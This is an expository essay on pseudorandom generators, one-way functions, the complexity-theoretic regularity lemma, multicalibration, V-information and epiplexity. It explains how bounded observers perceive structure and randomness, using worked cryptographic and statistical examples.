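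For a modulus with hundreds of digits, the sequence typically takes too long to repeat for anyone to see it happen. But a long period alone does not make a sequence unpredictable. Blum and colleagues also studied a generator that outputs the decimal digits of a fraction whose denominator is a prime P. For P = 503, the digits repeat only every 502 places, and every pair of digits appears among them. Yet the six consecutive digits 433399 are enough to recover the whole sequence. The continued fraction for 0.433399 produces the approximations 1/2, 3/7, 10/23, 13/30 and 218/503, and only the last agrees with all six digits. Dividing 218 by 503 then gives every later digit.

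Blum and colleagues had a better argument for the squaring generator, based on the fact that predicting its bits would solve a problem number theorists believe to be hard. The square roots of 16 modulo 77 are 4, 18, 59 and 73. A quick calculation rules out 18 and 59 without using the factors of 77. Of the other two, 4 is a square modulo 77, since 9² leaves a remainder of 4, and 73 is not. The number before 16 in the sequence must be a square, so it is 4. Because 4 and 73 add up to an odd number, one is even and the other odd. Anyone who could work out the output bit before 16 would therefore know which of the two is a square.

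This is easy with a small modulus such as 77, because one can factor it and check. For a very large N, nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, or to tell such squares from non-squares without the factors. The quadratic residuosity assumption is that no efficient method exists for telling them apart. Even a method that was right 51 percent of the time would violate the assumption, because one could multiply the number by many random squares, apply the method to each product and combine the answers into a nearly certain one. Under this assumption, no efficient method can guess the preceding bit of the sequence noticeably better than chance. By Yao's theorem, the output then passes every efficient test.

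### One-way functions

Some generators don't need this particular assumption. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on almost all inputs. Goldreich presents the theorem that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions exist.

If a generator doubles the length of its seed, the map from seed to output is a one-way function. Otherwise a player could win the game by trying to recover a seed from the string, since almost no random string of that length comes from a seed.

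The other direction is difficult in general but has a simple special case. Suppose a one-way function f is one-to-one and its output is as long as its input x. Given f(x) and a randomly chosen set of positions in x, no efficient method can guess the parity of the bits at those positions noticeably better than a coin toss. Applying f repeatedly and outputting the parity each time produces a pseudorandom sequence. Because f has scrambled the bits, their parity is hidden from every efficient observer, as the parity of three coins was hidden from the linear observer.

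Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle an open question by showing that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. If there were no such problems, an efficient method could invert any easily computed function. Proving that such problems exist might not be enough to show that one-way functions do, since it would guarantee only that some inputs are hard, and a one-way function has to be hard to invert for almost all inputs. The security of the squaring generator is even less certain, because a large quantum computer could factor N efficiently.

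### A million bits from a 128-bit seed

A generator built from the widely used AES cipher can stretch a 128-bit seed into a million bits. A generator based on squaring modulo a 128-bit number would not be safe, because ordinary computers can factor numbers of that size. The formal definition of a pseudorandom generator describes what happens as seeds grow and guarantees nothing at a fixed length, so confidence in any 128-bit generator comes from the failure of known attacks.

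The 2¹²⁸ seeds (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) produce at most that many outputs, out of about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible strings of a million bits. An unbounded observer can list every output and check whether a given string is among them. Coin tosses would produce a string on the list with a chance of at most 1 in 2⁹⁹⁹⁸⁷². The first 200 bits normally leave only one possible seed, so the unbounded observer can predict the remaining 999,800 bits without error. An efficient observer that has seen the same 200 bits still has an even chance of guessing each remaining bit wrong. Testing a billion seeds a second, it would need about 10²² years to try them all.

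Poor measurement doesn't explain the difference. If an instrument misread one bit in ten, the true seed's output would still match about 900,000 of the million readings, while a wrong seed's would match about 500,000. The unbounded observer could easily tell them apart.

For the efficient observer, the best summary of the string is "a million fair coin tosses". By Shalizi and Moore's standard, this summary needs to record nothing about the past, because even the whole past would not improve the observer's forecasts. It also does well by Millidge's standard, because replacing the string with real coin tosses barely changes the answer to any efficient query. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably longer on pseudorandom bits, an observer could tell them from real coin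 tosses by timing it. Likewise, an efficient compression program that shortened the generator's outputs would distinguish them from coin tosses, which can almost never be compressed.

The unbounded observer has a much better summary, consisting of the generator's program and the 128-bit seed. This summary keeps a few facts from the old one, such as the proportion of ones, because the seed determines them, but it replaces the main claim that the bits are independent. A somewhat larger budget doesn't bring an observer partway to the new summary, even if the seed was on a fixed list of possible summaries all along. An observer that tries half of the seeds has about an even chance of finding the complete description, and otherwise it still sees only noise.

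### Encryption

Any structure can be hidden in this way. Kalai describes a simple cipher that combines each bit of a message with the matching bit of a generator's output, writing 0 if the two agree and 1 if they differ. With the repeating bits from the modulus 77, the message 10110010 and the generator output 10011001 give the ciphertext 00101011. Combining the ciphertext with the same output again restores the message, so a receiver needs only the seed, which serves as the key.

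Suppose an eavesdropper could tell encryptions of one message from encryptions of another 60 percent of the time. If the cipher used real coin tosses instead of the generator, the ciphertext would also be a string of coin tosses, and nobody could do better than 50 percent. The eavesdropper's success rate could therefore be used to tell which source the cipher used, with an advantage of 0.1 in the distinguishing game, which contradicts the generator's pseudorandomness.

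An encrypted novel contains characters, sentences and a plot. An unbounded observer could recover them by trying every key, since normally only one produces readable text. For an efficient observer without the key, these concepts are no more useful than treating the encrypted text as a series of coin tosses. Decryption makes the text usable, just as computing the parity helped the linear observer.

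### Imitating a function with a few tests

An observer with limited computing power can often describe a system better than by calling it "noise". *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proved that a simple summary can imitate any bounded function, however complicated, well enough to pass every test in any chosen family (the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma).

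Let g be the function to imitate. It assigns each input x a number between −1 and 1, and so does each test f in the family. For any accuracy ε, there is an imitation h such that every test in the family satisfies

| average of f(x)g(x) − average of f(x)h(x) | ≤ ε

and h is a simple combination of a limited number of the tests. The number depends on ε, not on how complicated g is.

The lemma guarantees that the tests cannot separate the inputs where the imitation h is too high from those where it is too low, but h need not agree with g on individual inputs. For example, if g is the parity of three coins and each test depends on only one coin, the constant 0 passes every test, although it never predicts the parity.

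The proof builds h step by step, starting from 0. If some test's correlation with g exceeds its correlation with h by more than ε, the proof adds ε times that test to h and checks the tests again. The negative of each test also counts as a test, so the same step applies when the correlation with h is too high. The process stops when no test's correlations with g and h differ by more than ε.

To see why the process stops, consider the average of (g − h)², the squared error. Adding εf to h lowers it by

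2ε × average of f(g − h) − ε² × average of f²

The first average is larger than ε and the second is at most 1, so the error falls by more than 2ε² − ε² = ε² at each step. The error starts at 1 or less and can't drop below 0, so the process takes at most 1/ε² steps, which is 100 for an accuracy of 0.1 and 10,000 for an accuracy of 0.01. In this version h can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, but Trevisan and colleagues show that cutting off its values at those limits preserves the bound.

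In an example with three coins, heads is +1, tails is −1, and g is +1 if most of the coins show heads and −1 otherwise. The tests are the values of the three coins, and ε is 0.1. Each coin's correlation with g starts at 0.5, which is above ε, so the process keeps adding coins to h. The table shows its progress after each round of adding all three coins.

| Weight of each coin in h | Correlation of each coin with g − h | Average squared error |
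|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 |

After 12 steps the process stops with h = 0.4 × (sum of the three coins). Nearly all the remaining error comes from the product of the three coins, which is their parity written as +1 or −1. The process has split the majority vote into a part that these tests can detect and a remainder that they cannot distinguish from noise. If the family of tests also included this product, the process would continue and capture the remainder too.

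The lemma also covers coarse descriptions of networks. Such a description divides the points of a network into groups and records only the fraction of possible links that exist between each pair of groups. A theorem by Frieze and Kannan, which Trevisan and colleagues derive from their lemma, shows that some grouping lets us estimate the number of links between any two separate sets of points to within ε times the square of the number of points in the network. The number of groups needed depends only on ε, not on the size of the network. However, the result is informative only for dense networks. In a million-person network where everyone has 200 friends, there are 100 million friendships, but with ε = 0.01 the permitted error is 10 billion.

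The lemma guarantees that a simple imitation exists, but a bounded observer may be unable to find it. Checking three coins is easy, but if the family contains every program of up to 1,000 bits, finding a test that still shows a difference could require checking about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

### Calibrated forecasts

Research on fair prediction led to the same mathematics. A predictor is multiaccurate if its average forecast is right within each of many groups chosen in advance. For example, a rain forecast must be right on average for the coast, for the mountains and for weekends. Multicalibration is stricter. It must rain on the coast on about 30 percent of the days when the predictor gives the coast a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast and group. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, show that multiaccuracy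 is equivalent to passing the tests in the regularity lemma, with the groups serving as the tests.

*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends the parallel to networks. Multiaccuracy corresponds to Frieze and Kannan's theorem, and a strict form of multicalibration corresponds to Szemerédi's older, stronger theorem that a large dense network can be split into parts with links that look random.

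Multicalibration makes the forecast itself a coarse-graining, which groups all days with the same forecast and drops every other detail about them. Within such a group, knowing whether a day belongs to one of the chosen categories barely helps to predict rain. This resembles Shalizi and Moore's requirement, except that the dropped details need only be useless to a stated family of tests. A richer family could require grouping the same days differently.

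### Larger budgets

If the tests are all the circuits up to some size s, the imitation has to be larger than they are, by a factor that grows as a power of 1/ε. Trevisan and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. For every size s, there is a function g that a somewhat larger circuit computes exactly but that has almost no correlation with anything a circuit of size s can compute. Any imitation of size s therefore fails once the larger circuit becomes one of the tests. They conclude in the 2008 preliminary version of their paper that no imitation of a fixed polynomial size can pass the tests of every polynomial-time observer.

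However, the counterexample depends on choosing g after fixing the size of the imitation. *Supersimulators* (2025) strengthens the lemma, and *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) explains how the stronger version avoids the counterexample. If g is fixed first, at least one size within a bounded range lets an imitation pass tests larger than itself. So for a given phenomenon, the summary is stable at some levels of computing power, meaning that an observer with moderately more would find almost nothing to correct.

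The squared-error argument shows why one might expect this. Each time larger tests expose a flaw, correcting it reduces the squared error by at least ε², so with ε = 0.1 there can be at most 100 corrections. But if the permitted size squares at every correction, it may have to grow from s to s raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰ before the process stops. The argument therefore guarantees that a stable budget exists, but not that any real observer could reach it.

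Functions with longer outputs are harder to imitate. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (2025) covers functions that output ℓ bits instead of one, but the imitations it constructs have polynomial size only if 2^ℓ is polynomial. This allows outputs of perhaps a few dozen bits, but not a million-bit description of a physical system.

### Is the hardness artificial?

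People design pseudorandom generators to hide structure, but nobody designed gases, weather or living cells to do so. On this view, cryptography shows that an adversary could hide structure from an observer with limited computing power, but it gives no reason to expect structure hidden in this way in natural systems.

The fraction generator supports the objection. Its binary version is a discrete form of a standard model of chaos, which repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. The model's output has the statistics of coin tosses, yet Blum and colleagues recovered the discrete version's seed from a short stretch of digits. Disorderly behavior can therefore have structure that an efficient observer can find, even when its statistics look random.

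A partial reply is that the definition of pseudorandomness doesn't mention a designer. Blum and colleagues present their squaring generator as a dynamical system, with a state, a law that changes it and an observer who sees only the state's parity, which is a coarse-grained version of it. The coarse-graining doesn't have to be chosen especially carefully, since reporting whether the number lies in the lower or upper half of its range hides the sequence equally well. The reply is only partial because the designers did choose the law carefully and kept the primes secret.

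Goldreich notes that if a generator has unlimited running time, one can prove, without unproved assumptions, that some generators pass every test below an exponential size. The proof uses a randomly chosen list of outputs. There are so few small circuits compared with possible lists that a random list almost certainly passes all their tests. Undetectable structure is therefore typical of short lists of long strings. The proof doesn't show that nature contains such lists, because physical processes also have limited time, and nobody knows how to produce such a list efficiently without an assumption like the existence of one-way functions.

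The hardcore lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo first proved and Trevisan and colleagues derive from their own result, shows that a mildly hard question has a core that looks like noise to efficient programs, whether or not anyone designed it. Suppose every program up to a certain size gets a yes-or-no question wrong in at least 5 percent of cases. Then there is a weighted collection, spread over at least 5 percent of the cases, on which every somewhat smaller program does barely better than a coin toss. One can find this collection by building an imitation h of the correct answer g and weighting each case by the size of the error, |g − h|. It remains to be shown that the questions people ask about nature are even mildly hard in this sense. Random networks with hidden groups are a candidate for hardness that nobody designed.

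Goldreich uses a coin toss to illustrate how randomness depends on the observer. Someone who has to call the outcome while the coin is in the air may have instruments that record its motion precisely, yet be unable to process the readings before it lands. With a fast enough computer connected to the instruments, the same person might guess much better than chance. The obstacle here is a deadline of about a second, which a faster computer could meet, whereas a one-way function would be too hard for any feasible computer to invert once its inputs were long enough.

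Natural systems may also mix unpredictable details with patterns that observers can learn. Finzi and colleagues give the example of chaotic systems, whose exact state a bounded observer cannot predict far ahead, but it can learn how often the system visits each kind of state. They also point to the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton in which recognizable objects form, move and interact. An efficient observer can include these patterns in its summary of either system, but it can find no such patterns in the output of a good pseudorandom generator.

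## An encrypted message: information that computation makes usable

Encrypting a message does not change how much information it carries, by the standard measure. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them.

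The main example is RSA, a cipher in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but nobody can feasibly decrypt without the matching private key. RSA treats a message as a number, raises it to a published power and keeps the remainder after division by a published modulus. With a power of 7 and a modulus of 77, the message 2 becomes 51, because 2⁷ = 128 = 77 + 51. Someone who knows the private key, here 43, raises 51 to that power, again keeps the remainder, and gets 2 back. Each ciphertext comes from exactly one message, so ciphertext and plaintext have the same mutual information with any label, such as whether the message is about troops or supplies. A clerk without the private key can guess the label from the plaintext, but with a realistic modulus the ciphertext doesn't help her guess it.

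### Defining V-information

Xu and colleagues describe the observer by a set V of forecasting rules, called a predictive family. Each rule f takes the data x and returns a forecast f[x], which gives a probability to every possible value of Y, the quantity to be predicted. The rule must also return a forecast f[∅] when there are no data. A forecast's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits, and a correct forecast made with certainty gives zero.

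V-entropy is the lowest average cost that rules in V can achieve, and V-information is how much the data lower it:

H_V(Y) = lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](Y), over all f in V

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y), over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If no rule reaches the lowest value exactly, the definition uses the value that rules in V can approach.

V must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. For every forecast that a rule in V can give, V must contain a rule that gives the same forecast whatever the data are, and also without data. This lets the observer keep its best no-data forecast after seeing the data, so V-information is never negative. It is also zero whenever X and Y are independent. Suppose a family broke this condition by containing only one rule for predicting a fair coin. Without data, the rule gives each side 50 percent. With data, which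 here are the result of an unrelated second coin, it gives 90 percent to the side that the second coin landed on. The rule's average log loss is 1 bit without the data and about 1.74 bits with them, so the data would carry about −0.74 bits of information. Adding a rule that always gives each side 50 percent raises this to 0.

### From mutual information to linear regression

If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information. For each x, a rule's average cost splits into two parts:

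average cost at x = H(Y | x) + KL(true distribution at x ‖ f[x])

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the forecast is from the true distribution and is zero only when the two agree. An unrestricted observer can forecast the true distribution for each x, which leaves only Shannon's entropy. The same argument applies when the observer has no data, so the difference between the two cases is Shannon's mutual information.

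A much smaller family gives linear regression. Each rule forecasts a bell curve with a fixed variance of 1/2, centred on a linear function of x, or on any constant when there are no data. With natural logarithms, the loss is the squared distance from Y to the centre, plus a constant. The lowest average loss, apart from that constant, is the variance of Y without data and the regression's mean squared error with data. The V-information is the difference between them, which equals R² times the variance of Y, where R² is the fraction of the variance that the regression explains. If the variance is 4 and the mean squared error is 1, R² is 0.75 and the V-information is 3. Because the variance depends on the units of Y, measuring Y in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the V-information by 10,000.

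### The parity of three coins again

Logistic regression forecasts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of its inputs, converted to a probability between 0 and 1. When Y is the parity of three fair coins and all the weights are zero, the model always forecasts one half, and its average loss is 1 bit. Because Y is uncorrelated with each coin, no small change in the weights lowers this loss. The loss is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so no large change lowers it either. The V-information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

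Yet a logistic regression can copy the cutoff on the number of ones that gets six of the eight cases right. Its confidence grows with distance from the cutoff, so it is highest on 000 and 111, the two patterns it gets wrong. With a weight of −1 on each bit, its average log loss is 1.13 bits, which is worse than always forecasting one half.

If another program computes the parity first, the regression's only input equals Y. With a large enough weight, its forecasts get arbitrarily close to certainty, so the V-information is 1 bit. The table compares this with two other ways of processing the coins.

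| What the observer receives | Information for an unlimited observer | Information for logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| All three bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The first bit, and the parity of the other two | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Whether ones are in the majority | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits |
| The parity of all three | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If only the summaries in the two middle rows were available, the observers would choose differently, even though they differ only in the calculations they can do. The unlimited observer would choose the first bit and the parity of the others, because it can combine them into Y. Logistic regression can't combine them, so it would do better with the majority. The observers would agree again if the parity of all three bits were available, because any observer that can read a summary containing the answer can use it. Computing power therefore changes the ranking only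 of summaries that need further work.

### What happens to the data processing inequality

Logistic regression gains when the majority replaces the three bits, although this discards most of their information about Y. Xu and colleagues describe such gains as a violation of the data processing inequality, and so do Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, deny that it is one, because processing only makes existing information more usable. They are talking about two different inequalities. The theorem about unbounded observers is that, for any processing step t,

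I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

and neither decryption nor the parity example contradicts it. The inequality that fails is the one with I_V in place of I.

Even that inequality holds if V is rich enough. Suppose that for every rule f in V, V also contains the rule that first applies t to the data and then applies f. Any cost that V can achieve from t(X), it can then also achieve from X, so

H_V(Y | X) ≤ H_V(Y | t(X))

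and subtracting both sides from H_V(Y) gives

I_V(t(X) → Y) ≤ I_V(X → Y)

Logistic regression fails the condition because computing the parity of the three bits and then applying a logistic regression is not itself a logistic regression on those bits. The apparent gain comes from computation that V does not include. If computing t takes r steps, an observer with s steps who receives t(X) can do no better than an observer with r + s steps who receives X.

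The violation isn't due to the logarithmic loss. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves that processing cannot help an observer who can use any decision rule, whatever the loss function, as long as the number of possible actions is finite.

The condition also implies that efficient processing cannot increase V-information for a realistic observer, if V contains all polynomial-time rules. Adding a polynomial-time step to one of these rules gives another rule that is already in V. Decryption with a private key can increase V-information, because an eavesdropper without the key has no efficient way to decrypt the message.

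### Rules that exist but that nobody can find

V-entropy depends on the best rule in V, whether or not anyone could find it. This matters for the RSA example because, for any particular public key, there is a short, fast program with the matching private key written into it. If V contained all short, fast programs, it would contain this one, and the ciphertext would have as much V-information as the plaintext.

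Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by letting V be a class of language-processing functions, for which they say the ciphertext has about zero V-information. Another solution is to generate a new key pair for each message and include the public key in the data, so that no single built-in key helps. The cipher must then mix random padding into each message. Otherwise an eavesdropper who expects either "attack" or "retreat" can encrypt both with the public key and see which one matches the ciphertext.

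### Predicting forwards and backwards

Unlike mutual information, V-information is asymmetric. A one-way function h is easy to compute but infeasible to invert, so Xu and colleagues conclude that I_V(X → h(X)) is much larger than I_V(h(X) → X) when V contains all polynomial-time rules.

The gap is this large only if the function hides nearly all of its input, which one-wayness alone doesn't guarantee. For example, a function could copy the first nine-tenths of its input unchanged and apply a one-way function to the rest. This function is also one-way, because nobody can efficiently recover the whole input, but its output reveals nine-tenths of the input to everyone.

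Limits on computation can also reveal how far apart in time two observations are. Xu and colleagues generated 20-frame videos of two digits moving under deterministic rules, in which every pair of frames has the same mutual information. They estimated the V-information between frames for one type of neural network and linked the frames that were easiest to predict from each other. This recovered the order of frames less than nine steps apart. An unbounded observer could not have recovered the order from mutual information, because such an observer could predict any frame equally well from any other.

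### Estimating V-information from samples

In practice an analyst has only a sample of N examples. With no limit on V and no repeated inputs, a rule that memorised the sample would have a cost of zero, even if X were pure noise. Restricting V rules out much of this memorising. Xu and colleagues prove that if the logarithms of all the forecast probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

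| estimated I_V − true I_V | ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R is the family's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its rules can fit random noise in a sample of size N. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For B = 5 and 95 percent confidence, the second term is 0.27 with 10,000 examples and 0.027 with a million. The guarantee applies to the rule in V that fits the sample best, but training a neural network may not find that rule, as Zhang and colleagues note.

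Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate V-information by training a model twice, once with the inputs and once with blank inputs, and testing both versions on new examples. The same two models give a value for a single example, its pointwise V-information:

PVI(x → y) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Here g′ is the model trained with inputs and g the one trained without. Suppose three labels are equally common. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 1.43 bits, and if it gives 0.05, the PVI is −2.74 bits. A negative value means the model would have done better on this example without the input. The average PVI over all examples is the V-information. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the examples with the lowest PVI were mislabelled.

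Analysts can use the same method to test a summary. Zhang and colleagues studied tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. For a small language model, the full tweets contained 0.649 bits of V-information about the label, and a hand-picked set of offensive words alone contained 0.563 bits. Reducing each tweet to those words would therefore lose little of the information that the model can use, but much of what a person needs to recognise politely worded hatred.

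### Who chooses V?

One objection is that the analyst chooses V, so the result may reflect that choice more than the data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example with two systems that receive the same signal. One always classifies it correctly, and the other is wrong half the time. Relative to a shared family that contains the correct rule, both have 1 bit of V-information, because the measure describes the best rule in the family, not the rule a system uses. If the analyst instead assigned the second system a family of constant forecasts, its V-information would be 0. The data do not determine which family is right, so the analyst needs separate evidence about what the system can compute.

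Xu and colleagues see an advantage in V making the assumptions explicit. Their experiments show how much the choice of V can matter. Some methods for fair decision-making process people's records until an opposing neural network can no longer detect an attribute such as race or gender. On three standard datasets, other types of network could still detect the attribute in records processed to defeat one type.

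The choice of observer matters less when observers are similar and the task is easy. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared the PVI of individual examples across several language models. On a large dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, correlations between models were above 0.80. On the grammar dataset, which seemed harder, they were between 0.40 and 0.65.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, used the dependence on V to compare people with machines. They asked a language model to select or pass over product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and measured how well a listing's text predicted the decision. Listings created before the release of ChatGPT had 0.645 bits of machine-usable information, out of a possible 1 bit, and later listings had 0.143 bits more. For human decisions the difference was −0.015 bits, indistinguishable from zero. The study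 is observational, so it doesn't show that sellers were adapting to machines. The two estimates also used different methods, since people judged how predictable their own choices were, whereas a second language model predicted the machine's decisions.

The choice of V also affects whether two observers count as having learned the same thing. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two neural networks' internal representations as similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task to the other. It shows that representations can look different to an observer restricted to simple transformations but identical to an observer allowed more flexible ones. Evidence that networks converge on the same abstractions therefore depends partly on how much computation the comparison allows.

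### Computational entropy in cryptography

Cryptographers had been defining entropy for observers with limited computing power for decades before V-information. In Andrew Yao's 1982 definition, a source has k bits of entropy if no efficient method can compress its output below k bits and then restore it. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby instead said a source has k bits if no efficient test can distinguish it from some source that really has k bits. Cryptographers call this pseudoentropy, or HILL entropy after the four researchers' initials. The output of a secure generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits has a Shannon entropy of at most 128 bits, but a million bits by either computational definition.

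The two definitions agree for unbounded observers but not always for bounded ones. Reyzin (2011), in *Some Notions of Entropy for Cryptography*, explains that Yao entropy is never lower than HILL entropy but can be higher, because a test may expose a source's structure without helping anyone compress it. Each definition also depends on the size of the permitted tests and the advantage they must achieve, so a source has a range of computational entropies. Reyzin adds that it is unclear which of the many variants is "right".

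These gaps between real and apparent entropy are useful in cryptography. According to *Computational Entropy* (Vadhan, 2019), every one-way function has such a gap, and cryptographers build pseudorandom generators by enlarging it through repetition and hashing. Apparent entropy can also be lower than real entropy, and cryptographers use that kind of gap to build commitment schemes, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope.

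V-entropy has a similar gap, which *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) defines as V-entropy minus Shannon entropy. This equals the KL divergence from the true distribution that remains under the best rule in V. When logistic regression is used to predict parity, the gap is 1 bit. A theorem of Vadhan and Zheng, which *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* extends, connects this gap to the cryptographic one. For short labels, Y appears to efficient observers to have k extra bits of entropy exactly when every efficient attempt to reproduce its distribution from X has a KL divergence of at least k, up to negligible errors. So if V contains all efficient rules, the two gaps are essentially the same.

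Taking V to be all polynomial-time rules leaves the analyst much less freedom and restores the data processing inequality for efficient processing. But nobody can search through all those rules. Although any rule someone has tried gives an upper limit on the V-entropy, showing that no better rule exists usually requires an unproved assumption, such as the existence of one-way functions. V-entropy also depends only on how well the best rule predicts, not on how much structure the rule contains. Finzi and colleagues measure that structure with epiplexity.

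## Neural networks trained on simple automata: how the structure learned changes with compute

Finzi and colleagues judge a forecasting rule by both its length and its accuracy, which lets them measure how much structure an observer extracts from data. In one of their experiments with cellular automata, an observer with more computing power extracts less structure.

### A model and a remainder

Suppose someone wants to record 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Listing every toss takes 1,000 bits. A shorter record first describes the coin, then lists the tosses in a code designed for that coin. The coded tosses take about 469 bits, so if the description takes 50 bits, the total is about 519. For only 20 tosses, the same method takes about 59 bits, so a plain list of 20 bits is better. According to the minimum description length principle, the best model of the data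 is the one that makes this two-part total smallest.

Finzi and colleagues add a time limit. For data X of n bits and a limit T, they consider every program P that can do two things within T(n) steps: calculate the probability of a given string, and generate strings with those probabilities. P* is the program with the lowest value of

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the program's length in bits. Epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") and time-bounded entropy are the two parts of this lowest total:

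S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

Epiplexity, S_T, measures the structure that an observer with time limit T would put into its model. Time-bounded entropy, H_T, measures what still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

Raising the time limit can't lengthen the total, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. But the two parts don't always both shrink. With more time, the best model may be longer but leave less unexplained, or it may be both shorter and more accurate.

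### Pseudorandom output has almost no epiplexity

For a pseudorandom generator G that stretches a random k-bit seed to n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that an observer limited to polynomial time finds

n − 2 − nε < H(G(seed)) ≤ n + c

S(G(seed)) ≤ c + nε

Here ε is the largest advantage any efficient player can have in the distinguishing game, and c is a constant. If n is a million and ε is one in a billion, nε is only 0.001 bits. The observer's program can't have the seed built in, because the definition averages over all seeds.

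The proof shows that a model that predicts the generator's output well could be used to tell that output from coin tosses. A model saves at least t bits on an n-bit string if it gives the string a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can have a probability this high, and coin tosses produce one of them with a chance of at most 2^−t. The generator produces one with a chance of at most 2^−t + ε, because otherwise checking for a high probability would distinguish its output from coin tosses. Adding this up for t from 1 to n gives an average saving of at most 1 + nε bits, so the remainder takes up nearly all n bits. Describing the string as coin tosses takes at most n + c bits, so the best description has almost no bits left for a model.

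A deterministic function can therefore raise time-bounded entropy:

H(G(seed)) − H(seed) > n − k − nε − c

No deterministic function can raise Shannon entropy, but time-bounded entropy can rise because an efficient observer can run the generator forwards but not backwards. If a short, fast program could recover the input of a one-to-one function from its output, the observer could use the input to describe the output, and the total description length could grow by little more than the length of that program.

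The generator adds no structure. Finzi and colleagues also prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to log n. For a string of a billion bits, log₂ n is only 30, so this result guarantees very little structure. The evidence that data can contain large amounts of learnable structure comes from experiments.

### Estimating structure from a training curve

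Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as models. Listing every weight of a trained network can greatly overstate how much it has learned, especially if it is large and trained on little data. They instead measure, in two ways, how long a description of the training that produced the weights must be.

In prequential coding, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each training example using the network's current forecast. Both networks then train on that example, so they stay identical. By the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network. Subtracting what the same data would cost under the final network leaves an estimate for the network alone:

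|P| ≈ sum over training examples of (cost when first seen − cost under the final network)

The estimate is the area between the training curve and its final level. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per example to 4 over the first 1,000 examples and then stays at 4, the estimate is 3,000 bits. The estimate is near zero for noise, because the loss never falls, and small for a very simple pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

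This estimate is only heuristic. Both quantities in the subtraction are upper limits on the true lengths, and the difference between two upper limits need not be an upper limit. The argument also depends on a theorem about programs with unlimited time, so the short description it implies may take longer to run than the budget allows.

Requential coding is more rigorous than prequential coding. A teacher network trains on the real data, while a student network trains on examples that the teacher generates. A receiver who already has the student needs only enough information to correct the student's forecasts towards the teacher's. The amount needed is roughly the KL divergence between the two forecasts, and adding it up over training gives the length of an explicit description of the student with a known running time. Requential coding is typically 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding.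 Prequential estimates are usually several times larger than requential ones, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly in tests that included ten elementary automata.

Unlike V-entropy, these estimates count training time. Training a network with N weights on D tokens (symbols of the data, such as cell values) takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running it on M test tokens takes another 2NM. Finzi and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and kept the one with the shortest total description at each compute budget. They used transformers, the kind of network used in current language models, so a different kind of program might describe the same data more briefly.

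### Rules 15, 30 and 54

The main automaton experiment used a row of 64 cells. Finzi and colleagues ran each rule for 1,000 steps from a random start, to get past its early behavior, then gave the networks the resulting row and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. They estimated both quantities by requential coding for a test set of 100 million tokens, counting only the bits needed to describe the later rows.

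| Rule | New value of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low | Levels off quickly |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | Maximal | None | Makes no progress |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High | Keeps improving with more compute |

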